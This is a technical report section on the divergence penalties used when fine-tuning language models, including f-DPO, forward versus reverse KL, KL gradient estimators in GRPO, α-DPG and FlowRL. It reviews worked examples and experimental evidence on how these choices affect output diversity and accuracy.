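f-DPO, the method in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changes the target by replacing the penalty with another f-divergence, Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Repeating the derivation gives r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant, so f′ replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss. For a forward-KL penalty, f′(u) = −1/u. With an even reference model, β = 0.1 and a 70–30 vote, the target then suggests tea 5.6% of the time instead of 0.02%. Part of this difference arises because the same β does not represent the same strength of penalty under the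 two divergences.

*f-PO* (2024) instead keeps the target and changes the divergence that measures the policy's distance from it. Its best-performing version uses α-divergences, a family that ranges between forward and reverse KL. It also has a simplified loss for ordinary pairs of answers. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that this simplified loss does not generally have the same optimum as the original loss, so changing the divergence can also change the target.

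Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep reverse KL but separate its two parts. Their objective, Soft Preference Learning, gives the policy's entropy a weight α and its cross-entropy with the reference model a weight β. The best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Adding the entropy bonus from earlier in the report, with weight η, gives a DPO-style loss in which α = β + η multiplies the policy's log odds and β multiplies the reference model's. Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. At β = 0.1, DPO's target favors the majority's answer by about a million to one. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the odds to 1,024 to 1, and raising it to 1 reduces them to 4 to 1, which matches the split in people's preferences.

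The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole texts, because the target is DPO's target raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to 1. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, so the chance of a nonsensical token accumulates over a long answer. Changing α/β preserves the ranking of whole texts by probability.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences and sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with higher sampling temperatures. In six, it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. Quality still fell at high values of α, which they attribute partly to random errors in the labels.

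They also tested whether greater diversity helps a model solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K. On the hardest problems, their model's chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO at a raised temperature. Their model needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The hardest problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

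In Slocum and colleagues' example, diversity falls because the KL penalty's entropy term has too little weight relative to the reward, though they attribute it to the penalty itself. When every label on a pair agrees, their DPO-style loss has no finite optimum, even with a larger α. A larger α does make the gradient shrink sooner, so some of the measured benefit of increasing α may come from where training stops.

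*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes entropy the objective and treats quality as a constraint. A developer then chooses a required level of quality instead of a weight for entropy.

### Treating preferences as evidence of a distribution

Yun and colleagues set out their distribution-learning proposal more fully in *Beyond RLHF* (2025). They assume that an ideal language model π* exists and that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

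π*(a)^γ / [π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ]

The constant γ determines how strongly the model's probabilities affect people's choices. Preferences are then evidence about π* itself, so the ideal distribution doesn't depend on a reference model or a KL penalty. Yun and colleagues argue that as data accumulate, RLHF must either reduce β to zero, which makes the best policy deterministic, or keep it positive, which leaves a permanent bias toward the reference model.

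One of the three training methods maximizes the likelihood of the recorded preferences and adds an explicit KL penalty. This penalty, which DPO's loss lacks, could discourage the policy from moving probability to answers outside the data. The second method fits a reward model, then trains the policy to reproduce the preferences predicted by that model. The third minimizes the reverse KL to an estimate of π*, which gives an objective like RLHF's with an additional entropy term.

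The forward KL from π* to each trained policy has a proven upper bound proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the policy can represent π* and that the data cover its answers well enough, so the result does not remove DPO's need for coverage. For the likelihood method, the bound is also proportional to 1/γ², so it is 100 times as large at γ = 0.1 as at γ = 1.

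A learned distribution can still be narrow. If 70% of people prefer coffee, the odds of coffee under the assumed π* are (7/3)^(1/γ). At γ = 1 these odds match the vote, but at γ = 0.1 coffee gets 99.98% of the probability, as it does under DPO at β = 0.1. Yun and colleagues usually set γ between 0 and 1. Their methods generally won more summarization comparisons than the baselines, but win rates do not measure the range of answers a policy keeps.

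## Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence

f-DPO, described in the previous section, replaces the reverse-KL penalty with another divergence. Developers can do the same in ordinary reinforcement learning. They usually choose forward KL, which becomes infinite if the policy drops anything the reference model can produce, and so seems to rule out collapse. But the penalty and the reward jointly determine the target distribution, so the first step is to work out what the new target looks like.

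### A family of divergences

An f-divergence between the policy and the reference model is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(u), with u = π(y)/π_ref(y)

where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0. An output that keeps its reference probability has u = 1 and adds nothing. The choice of f sets the price of every other change.

| Divergence | f(u) | f(u) as u falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0 |
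| Forward KL | −log u | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.35 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the KL divergence of each distribution from an even mixture of the two and averages the results. It never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. Close to the reference model, every f-divergence is proportional to f″(1), which is 1 for both KL directions and ¼ for Jensen-Shannon. A developer who switches from KL to Jensen-Shannon without changing β therefore also cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

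### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

For a single prompt, only one part of the forward KL depends on the policy. Leaving out the constant, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so the derivative has the same value, Λ, for every output:

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ

Solving for the policy gives

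π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ must exceed the highest reward, because otherwise some probabilities would be negative. As Λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls continuously from infinity toward zero, so exactly one Λ makes them add up to 1. There is no general formula for this Λ, but a numerical search finds it quickly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives this result for the case where the reference model can produce at least one of the best-rewarded outputs.

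In the earlier example with outputs A to D, where A is wrong and D is rare but earns the most, Λ is about 1.2067 at β = 0.1. The targets are:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.003% | 37% | 18% | 45% | 1.04 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 4% | 15% | 7% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Reverse KL | 0.05 | almost 0 | 9% | 5% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 2% | 7% | 4% | 87% | 0.52 |
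| Reverse KL | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.004 |
| Forward KL | 0.02 | 0.8% | 3% | 1.5% | 95% | 0.26 |

At β = 0.1, forward KL gives a narrower target than reverse KL, even though it is supposed to be mass-covering. At β = 0.05 the two targets are about equally broad, and at β = 0.02 the forward KL target is broader. How concentrated the target is therefore depends on β as well as on the direction of the KL penalty.

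Lower-reward outputs lose probability much faster under reverse KL than under forward KL. If an output's reward is Δ below the best, its probability under reverse KL falls exponentially in Δ/β. Under forward KL with a small β, its probability is roughly β π_ref(y)/Δ. At β = 0.001, B would still appear about once in 670 samples under forward KL, but its probability under reverse KL would be around 10⁻⁸⁶.

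The probability of bad answers declines just as slowly, which is why A keeps 4%. To make up for the reward lost on A, the forward-KL target has to put more probability on D. When β for reverse KL is adjusted so that its target has the same expected reward as the forward-KL target at β = 0.1, the reverse-KL target has an entropy of 0.99 nats, compared with 0.82 for the forward-KL target.

For a 0-or-1 reward, Λ comes from a quadratic equation, and the target accuracies are quite different from those under reverse KL. If the reference model is right half the time, β = 0.1 gives a target accuracy of 95% under forward KL and 99.995% under reverse KL. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, β = 0.3 gives 70% under forward KL and 2.7% under reverse KL. Forward KL penalizes the policy very lightly for making a rare output common, but heavily for making a common one vanish. As GX-Chen and colleagues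 note, equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions under either penalty, so forward KL does not raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

The forward-KL penalty does little to discourage outputs that are rare under the reference model, which is a serious problem when the reward is unreliable. Suppose the example had a fifth output, a piece of nonsense that the reward model overrates at 1.5 and the reference model produces once in a trillion samples. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL target would give it a probability of 86%, compared with about two in ten billion under the reverse-KL target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which the forward-KL optimum can put probability on outputs the reference model never produces, provided their reward is higher than that of anything it does produce. Developers added the KL penalty partly to keep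 policies away from such text, so this seems a major drawback to accept for the sake of diversity.

### Why the gradient has no fixed target

Maximizing reward with a reverse-KL penalty is the same as minimizing reverse KL to π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty is not the same as minimizing forward KL to any target h. If it were, training would amount to imitating samples from h.

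Minimizing KL(h‖π) means maximizing Σ h(y) log π(y), whose derivative with respect to π(y) is h(y)/π(y). The penalized objective has the derivative r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). The two need only match up to a scale factor a and a constant b shared by all outputs, since the probabilities must add up to 1 anyway. Setting them equal gives

h(y) = [a r(y) + b] π(y) + a β π_ref(y)

This "target" contains the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. The policy cancels out only if every output earns the same reward, in which case there is nothing to learn.

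A policy with a separate logit for each output shows the practical difference. Imitating samples from a fixed h would change each logit in proportion to h − π. The penalized objective changes it in proportion to

π(r − m) + β(π_ref − π)

where m is the policy's average reward. The first term is the ordinary reward gradient, which still carries the factor π and still favors whichever correct answer is already common. Forward KL helps through the second term. If C has fallen from 15% to 0.01%, the forward-KL penalty at β = 0.1 pulls its logit up by 0.015 per unit of step size. The reverse-KL penalty pulls it up by about 0.0001, because its pull also contains π. A forward-KL penalty can therefore rescue an answer that training has nearly eliminated, at least if the developer computes it exactly.

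Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence does not reliably prevent probability from concentrating. GX-Chen and colleagues tested both penalties with the ordinary reward on the task of printing 1 or 2 at random. With either penalty, their modified reward, MARA, gave more varied answers than the ordinary reward at the same accuracy.

### What the SQL experiments compared

The main evidence for changing the divergence comes from *The Choice of Divergence*, by Li and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to write SQL database queries. All the training questions came from the Bird dataset, and they tested the model on held-out Bird questions and a second dataset, Spider. In the table, "greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

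| Training | Bird, greedy (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

On Bird, the pass@16 scores for the three divergences are within a point of each other, but Jensen-Shannon has the highest greedy accuracy. On Spider, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon lead reverse KL by 5.1 and 3.5 points, though both remain well below the untrained model. Li and colleagues attribute this lead to the use of mass-covering divergences and say that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity.

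But their method also applies the reward and the penalty to different questions. Before training, they drew eight answers to each question from the starting model. Questions with at least six correct answers went into a "mastered" set if one further sample was also correct. All other questions went into an exploration set. Training then used only the reward on the 6,710 exploration questions and only the divergence on the 2,248 mastered ones, comparing the policy with stored answers from the starting model. Because no question had both, the optimum derived above does not describe this method.

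The reverse-KL baseline did not use this split. It trained on all 8,958 questions with the reward and the penalty together, using answers the policy produced itself and no stored answers. The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs therefore differ in the direction of the KL divergence, the source of the text, which questions carry a reward, and whether answers are filtered for correctness. Li and colleagues describe the forward-KL version as a form of experience replay, which mixes past successes into new training.

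On the mastered questions, where no reward applies, every f-divergence has the same optimum, the reference model. The direction of the divergence can therefore matter there only through the model's limited capacity or the path of training. There was no control run with reverse KL on the mastered questions to measure this effect, so the best evidence is indirect.

Changing how the questions are split affects the results more than changing the divergence. With Jensen-Shannon throughout, pass@16 ranged from 72.4% to 76.6% on Bird and from 84.1% to 90.3% on Spider as Li and colleagues varied which questions counted as mastered. The highest figures came from using every question for both purposes, which beat the untrained model on Bird but cut greedy accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's. The weight of the rehearsal term also matters. Jensen-Shannon scored 72.4% on Bird at a weight of 0.2, but at 0.01,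 the weight used for both KL directions, it scored 68.1%, well below reverse KL.

There is also some evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters. Li and colleagues ran three α-divergences, which lie between the two KL directions, with the same split and a weight of 0.01. Pass@16 rose at each step from the α-divergence nearest reverse KL to forward KL itself, going from 69.1% to 69.8%, 70.4% and 71.6% on Bird, and from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7% on Spider. This trend is better evidence than the headline comparison because the four runs differ only in the divergence and their order is the same on both tests. It is still not strong evidence, because the paper reports the best of three training runs for each method, chosen by pass@16 on Bird.

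The case against reverse KL is weaker. The reverse-KL run used the same clipping limit and sampling scheme as DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and scored 2.8 points higher on Bird and 3.9 higher on Spider, so the penalty preserved some of the model's range on these tests. Reverse KL did worse than DAPO on mathematics problems, which are further from the SQL training data. Li and colleagues report an average pass@k on those problems of 60.4% for the starting model, 52.6% for DAPO, 48.5% for reverse KL and 61.0% for forward KL.

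A separate experiment started with a model built to write SQL solutions in five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most outputs used a single style, while the model trained with forward KL still used several. If the styles were equally accurate, the reverse-KL target distribution would have kept their original proportions, so the collapse probably happened during training, before the model reached that target.

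Rehearsal can also narrow a policy. With only one stored answer per question, the loss is lowest when the policy always repeats that answer, whereas the exact forward KL is lowest when the policy matches the whole reference distribution. Li and colleagues saw a risk of this narrowing when they rehearsed every question. They recommend rehearsing only the questions that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, and keeping all eight answers.

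### Mathematics, and a limit on every fixed penalty

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each and compared pass@16 on six tests. With the most common KL estimator, reverse KL led on five, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and the 2024 AIME (32.2% against 22.3%), while forward KL led on the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%). That estimator is never negative, so it always pushes the policy in the same direction. When they subtracted an average penalty to avoid this, the results were closer, and forward KL led on MATH500. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

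The two papers may have tested different things under the name "forward KL". Li and colleagues replay answers that the starting model wrote. Yao and colleagues derive the forward KL as an average over the policy's own samples, reweighted to approximate samples from the reference model. A method that the policy has stopped using does not appear in those samples, so the penalty cannot bring it back.

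Yao and colleagues mainly study where the penalty enters the calculation, which made more difference than the direction of the KL divergence. GRPO usually penalizes each token for its own divergence. Their method also penalizes a token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, since an early token can commit the model to an unusual continuation. With reverse KL in both methods, this change raised pass@16 on the 2025 AIME from 22.0% to 45.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 50.9% to 42.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

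Even a correctly computed penalty can't prevent the optimal policy from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward lead is large enough. Theorem 3 of *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* covers policies that choose between strategies, with a fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty of weight β toward a reference that uses all of them. Let Δ be the difference in reward between the best and second-best strategies. For any probability below 100%, there is a finite threshold for Δ/β above which the optimal policy gives the best strategy at least that probability.

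The divergence affects only the size of the threshold. In the four-output example, D reaches 99% when Δ/β is about 1.9 under Jensen-Shannon, 6.8 under reverse KL and 53 under forward KL. This difference can matter. Suppose one method solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 80% of the time, and the reference model uses the second for 30% of its answers. At β = 0.001, the second method's probability is practically zero under reverse KL, but it is still 0.3% under forward KL, which gives the method a 53% chance of appearing in 256 samples.

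The theorem assumes that one strategy is best, so it does not cover cases where two strategies succeed equally often. It also describes only the optimum, which may differ from what a training run of ordinary length reaches. In the paper's experiments, adding a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty to GRPO did not consistently improve accuracy. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with no penalty, 43.3% with KL and 40.0% with Jensen-Shannon.

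### When the code applies a different divergence

A training program cannot sum over every possible output, so it estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Some popular estimators approximate the value of one divergence, but their gradients update the policy according to another. Tang and Munos pointed this out in a 2025 paper on pitfalls in estimating KL gradients. GX-Chen and colleagues cite that paper in noting that GRPO may have applied forward KL when its designers meant to use reverse KL.

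Let w = π_ref/π for the sampled token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the average value of each of the three standard estimators, k1, k2 and k3, and its average gradient when a developer adds it to the loss and differentiates it. The last two columns apply these results to the two-answer case from the start of the report, where the policy gives the answers probabilities of 90% and 10% and the reference model gives each 50%. The gradient is for the logit of the more common answer.

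| Estimator | Formula | Average gradient | Value in example | Gradient in example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | zero | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 | (log w)²/2 | reverse KL | 0.28 | 0.198 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | forward KL | 0.37 | 0.400 |

GRPO computes its KL penalty with k3, an estimator of reverse KL whose gradient is, on average, that of forward KL. The value of k3 is unbiased and never negative, so it looks ideal on a training chart. For one sampled token, its gradient is (1 − w)∇log π, where w is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Averaged over the policy's tokens, the ∇log π term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the remaining term, −w∇log π, the factor w turns the average into one over the reference model's tokens, which gives the gradient of forward KL. The error arises because differentiating the formula leaves out how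 a change in the policy alters which tokens it samples.

The result is a poor form of forward KL. If the reference model uses a token half the time and the policy uses it once in a thousand, the average pull on the token's logit is 0.499, which is correct for forward KL. But nearly all of that pull comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains the token, where w is 500. Most batches of 256 samples would not contain the token and would exert almost no pull. The average is also taken over prefixes sampled from the policy, so k3 cannot restore an opening the policy no longer writes. GRPO with k3 therefore has neither the reverse-KL target nor the forward-KL optimum derived above.

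Li and colleagues describe the reverse-KL baseline in their SQL results as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation. If that baseline used k3 in the loss, the row labeled "reverse KL" shows results for a noisy token-level forward KL on the policy's own samples, and the table mainly compares ways of sampling.

Yao and colleagues describe a correct version in verl, a widely used training library, that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Zhang and Ba give several other correct versions, including one that computes the KL exactly for the most likely tokens and samples the rest. Yao and colleagues penalize each token for later divergence as well as its own, which the full reverse KL requires. Zhang and Ba find that this does not help on long reasoning tasks and recommend penalizing each token only for its own divergence.

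Which divergence a run applies depends first on where the penalty enters. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward without differentiating it, k1 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient, but it gives no such gradient when placed in the loss. In the two-answer example, putting k3 in the reward gives an average gradient of −0.202, which drives the policy away from the reference model. GRPO adds a further problem because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that a KL term inside the reward distorts this step, and their runs with such a term collapsed at all three model sizes. Even when the KL term is outside the reward, the division weakens the penalty relative to the reward on problems the policy has nearly solved. At 99% accuracy, the reward gradient is about ten times as strong, as though β were a tenth of its stated value.

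The next step is to test the code on the two-answer case by feeding it the probabilities above, weighting each answer's gradient by the policy's probability, and adding the results. A sum of 0.198 indicates reverse KL, 0.400 indicates forward KL, and 0 indicates no penalty on average. The logged KL cannot replace this test because it is 0.37 for both k1 and k3. The test assumes fresh samples, and all three estimators drift from these values when a program reuses a batch after the policy has changed. The last step is to check whether any of the text the program averages over comes from the reference model, since a forward-KL penalty can reliably recover lost answers only if some of it does.

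## Training toward an explicit target distribution

The standard objective sets its target distribution indirectly, through the reward, the reference model and β. A developer can instead specify the target explicitly, then train the policy toward it by minimizing a divergence of their choice. Changing this divergence doesn't change the target, whereas changing the penalty in the standard objective does.

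### Writing down the target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, describe the wanted distribution by the averages it should have. "Every text is about sports" is a condition on each text. "Half of the texts mention a female character" is a condition on the whole distribution, which nobody can check by reading one text. Among all the distributions that meet the conditions, they choose the one with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). It has the form

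p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

where each φ measures a feature of the text and the λs take whatever values produce the required averages. (If every text must meet every condition, p is the filtered model.)

This is also the target of KL-penalized reward training with β = 1 and the sum of the λφ terms as the reward, but here the developer starts from the averages and works back to the reward. For example, a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, the odds must rise by a factor of 12.5, so λ must be ln 12.5, or 2.53.

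The formula gives the relative weight of any text but no direct way to sample from p, so Khalifa and colleagues train a policy π by minimizing the forward KL, KL(p‖π). This amounts to imitating samples from p, which they don't have, so they sample from a stand-in distribution q and multiply each text's gradient by p(y)/q(y). On average, this corrects for sampling from q instead of p. They start with the pretrained model as q and replace it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to p than q is. The method is a form of distributional policy gradient (DPG).

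Khalifa and colleagues tested models trained to produce only text that a classifier would rate as very positive. In 10,000 samples from a model trained with a reward and a KL penalty, one sentence appeared 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. With a 0-or-1 reward, the target distribution of that objective keeps the accepted texts in their original proportions, so the repetition shows that the model failed to reach that target. The sample texts they show from their own model each occurred once, but its output often failed to meet the required conditions. When all biographies had to be about scientists and half about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% about women.

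### Choosing the divergence

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended DPG to every f-divergence. It proved that the gradient of any such divergence between policy and target is an ordinary policy gradient, with the reward replaced by a score computed from the ratio u = p(y)/π(y). The table gives these scores, shifted so that a text scores 0 when the policy gives it its target probability.

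| Divergence | Score | u = 100 (far too rare) | u = 0.01 (far too common) | u = 0 (not in the target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Reverse KL | log u | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |

Forward KL is noisy because texts the policy samples too rarely get very large scores. Suppose the target is GPT-2 filtered to texts that contain "amazing", which make up about one in 1,000 of its samples. At the start of training, a batch of 256 samples has a 23% chance of including such a text, which then has u = 1,000. The other batches contain no examples of the texts the policy should learn to produce.

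When Go and colleagues tested training with required words, forward KL left the policy further from the target than any other divergence did, even as measured by forward KL. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged behind the others. On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest entropy, and it failed to reduce the other three divergences they tracked. Jensen-Shannon gave a good compromise between alignment and diversity on every task where they compared the divergences on both. The ranking of the divergences on the sentiment task stayed the same as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

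They also ran a control in which the target was a model with the same architecture as the policy, so the policy could match it exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at first, but the policy later spread to cover the rest of the target. A run that stopped early would therefore have looked collapsed. Forward KL remained noisy and slow in the control, so limited capacity was not its main problem.

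### α-DPG, step by step

Kruszewski and colleagues brought the approach to verifiable rewards, with the filtered model as the target. Their method, α-DPG, uses the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. (*The Choice of Divergence* numbers α the other way, so check which end is forward KL before comparing settings between papers.) Each training step goes as follows:

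1. Sample four answers to each problem from the current policy.
2. Run the checker, which gives v = 1 for a correct answer and v = 0 for a wrong one.
3. Estimate the reference model's accuracy, A, as the average of v · π_ref(y)/π(y) over the four answers. If the result is below 0.0001, use 0.0001.
4. For each answer, compute u = v · π_ref(y)/(A · π(y)), the target's probability divided by the policy's.
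5. Give the answer a score of u^(1−α) − 1, or 10 if that is lower.
6. Subtract the average score of the other answers to the same problem, and take a policy-gradient step.

The exponent in step 5 determines how much the proportions of the correct answers matter. Suppose the target gives one correct answer 10% and another 60%, while the policy gives them 0.1% and 90%. If A is known exactly, the scores from step 5 are:

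| α | Neglected correct answer (u = 100) | Overused correct answer (u = 0.67) | Wrong answer (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (99 before the limit) | −0.33 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 10 (31 before the limit) | −0.26 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −0.18 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | −0.0004 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, every correct answer scores about 0 and every wrong one scores −1. Step 6 removes any constant, so this is the same as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. At α = 0 and without the limit of 10, the score is u − 1, the forward-KL score given above.

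Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that explains what happens in between. If the policy is correct with probability m, and π_c is the policy restricted to its correct answers, then

D_α(π, F) = (1 − m^α)/(α(1 − α)) + m^α · D_α(π_c, F)

The first term depends only on accuracy, and the second only on accuracy and the mix of correct answers. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite. At α = 0.999, a policy that is nearly always right can offset about 10 nats of divergence from the right mix by gaining one percentage point of accuracy.

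Because A is estimated from only four answers, the method can correct the proportions only when a group contains at least two correct answers. If only one is correct, its ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) appears in both step 3 and step 4 and cancels, so u is 4 whether the answer is neglected or overused. Kruszewski and colleagues tried estimating A in advance from 128 samples of the reference model and found no clear advantage.

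### The Lean experiment

The experiments tested α-DPG on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The starting model was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. Of 10,000 solvable problems, 200 were held out for testing. Every method trained for 200 steps, with 512 generated proofs per step. GRPO ran without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. The last column gives the entropy of the premises (the lemmas and earlier theorems) that the proofs cite.

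| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Premise entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
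| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

The starting model overtook GRPO at about 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved the most problems, 177 of the 200, compared with 173 for the starting model and 162 for GRPO. At α = 0.999, α-DPG beat GRPO by 1.7 points with one attempt and by one problem with 256. This small difference was expected because the two methods have nearly the same gradient. For one test problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

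This is cleaner evidence about divergences than the SQL experiments in the previous section, because the α-DPG runs share a target and a source of samples and differ only in α. Some of the differences are small, though. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 reduced the number of problems solved at 256 attempts by nine, and raising it to 0.98 increased the number by four, so a lead of a few problems could easily be chance. GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty came within 1.3 points and three problems of α = 0.25. A GRPO variant that gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs scored 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9.

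A low α also makes the policy learn less in the same number of steps. The run with α = 0.25 gained about 7 points in pass@1, while GRPO gained about 15. In the Omni-MATH run by Yue and colleagues, most of the loss in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1. An earlier GRPO checkpoint with a pass@1 of 62% might therefore have kept most of its coverage too. Comparing the α = 0.25 run with a GRPO checkpoint of equal accuracy would show how much a low α helps beyond stopping GRPO early.

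Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that α-DPG is unstable without the limit on scores when α is about 0.5 or less, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

A simpler method avoids reweighting. The developer samples answers from the reference model, discards the wrong ones, and trains the policy to imitate the rest. Because the remaining answers are true samples from the filtered model, this training is a forward-KL fit to the same target that α-DPG uses at α = 0, as Kruszewski and colleagues show.

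Fine-tuning on a fixed pool of correct answers from the reference model only approximates the exact objective, partly because the policy can memorize the pool. The pool also contains few correct answers to hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including a correct answer. The exact objective weights every problem equally, but keeping all the correct answers gives a problem solved half the time 500 times the weight of one solved once in 1,000 attempts. Keeping the same number of answers for each problem fixes this imbalance for problems with enough correct answers. DPG samples from the policy as it improves, so it finds correct answers more often and can keep generating new ones.

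Neither method forces the policy to stop making mistakes. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is −log m plus the forward KL to π_c. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% with the same mix of correct answers lowers the total by only 0.095 nats. A policy that cannot have both full coverage and perfect accuracy will therefore tend to keep some probability on wrong answers. This is consistent with the pass@1 of 61.8% at α = 0, although short training could also explain it.

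### FlowRL and the objection to it

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also define a target first, but they approach it by reverse KL. Their target has the same form as in ordinary KL-penalized training. The contrast they draw between matching a distribution and maximizing reward therefore applies only to reward training with a weak penalty or none. (They write β for what is 1/β here, and their setting of 15 corresponds to 0.067.)

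FlowRL borrows its loss from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to their reward:

[log Z + log π(y) − r(y)/β − log π_ref(y)]²

A small additional network learns log Z. The loss is zero for every answer only if the policy equals the target. Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients exploded on long answers, because the log probability of a long answer is a sum over thousands of tokens. They therefore divided both log probabilities by the answer's length.

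That division changes the target. When the loss is zero, a correct answer y of length L has probability π_ref(y) · exp(cL), where c is the same for all correct answers to a problem. Training has to move probability from wrong answers to correct ones, so c is positive and longer correct answers gain more. If the reference model assigns 25% probability each to a 500-token and a 1,000-token correct answer, and all other answers are wrong, the new target assigns them about 39% and 61%.

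Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models and measured average accuracy over 16 attempts on six mathematics tests. With 32 billion parameters, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, PPO 43.3% and GRPO 38.3%. With 7 billion, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. FlowRL scored below PPO and GRPO on one test, AMC 2023, at both sizes, and the smaller FlowRL model trailed GRPO by 10 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, FlowRL's pass@16 was 56.3%, compared with 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of FlowRL's answers to AIME problems at nearly twice PPO's, but those ratings included wrong answers. The pass@16 result is better evidence of useful variety because it credits only correct answers, but FlowRL's lead on it is small.

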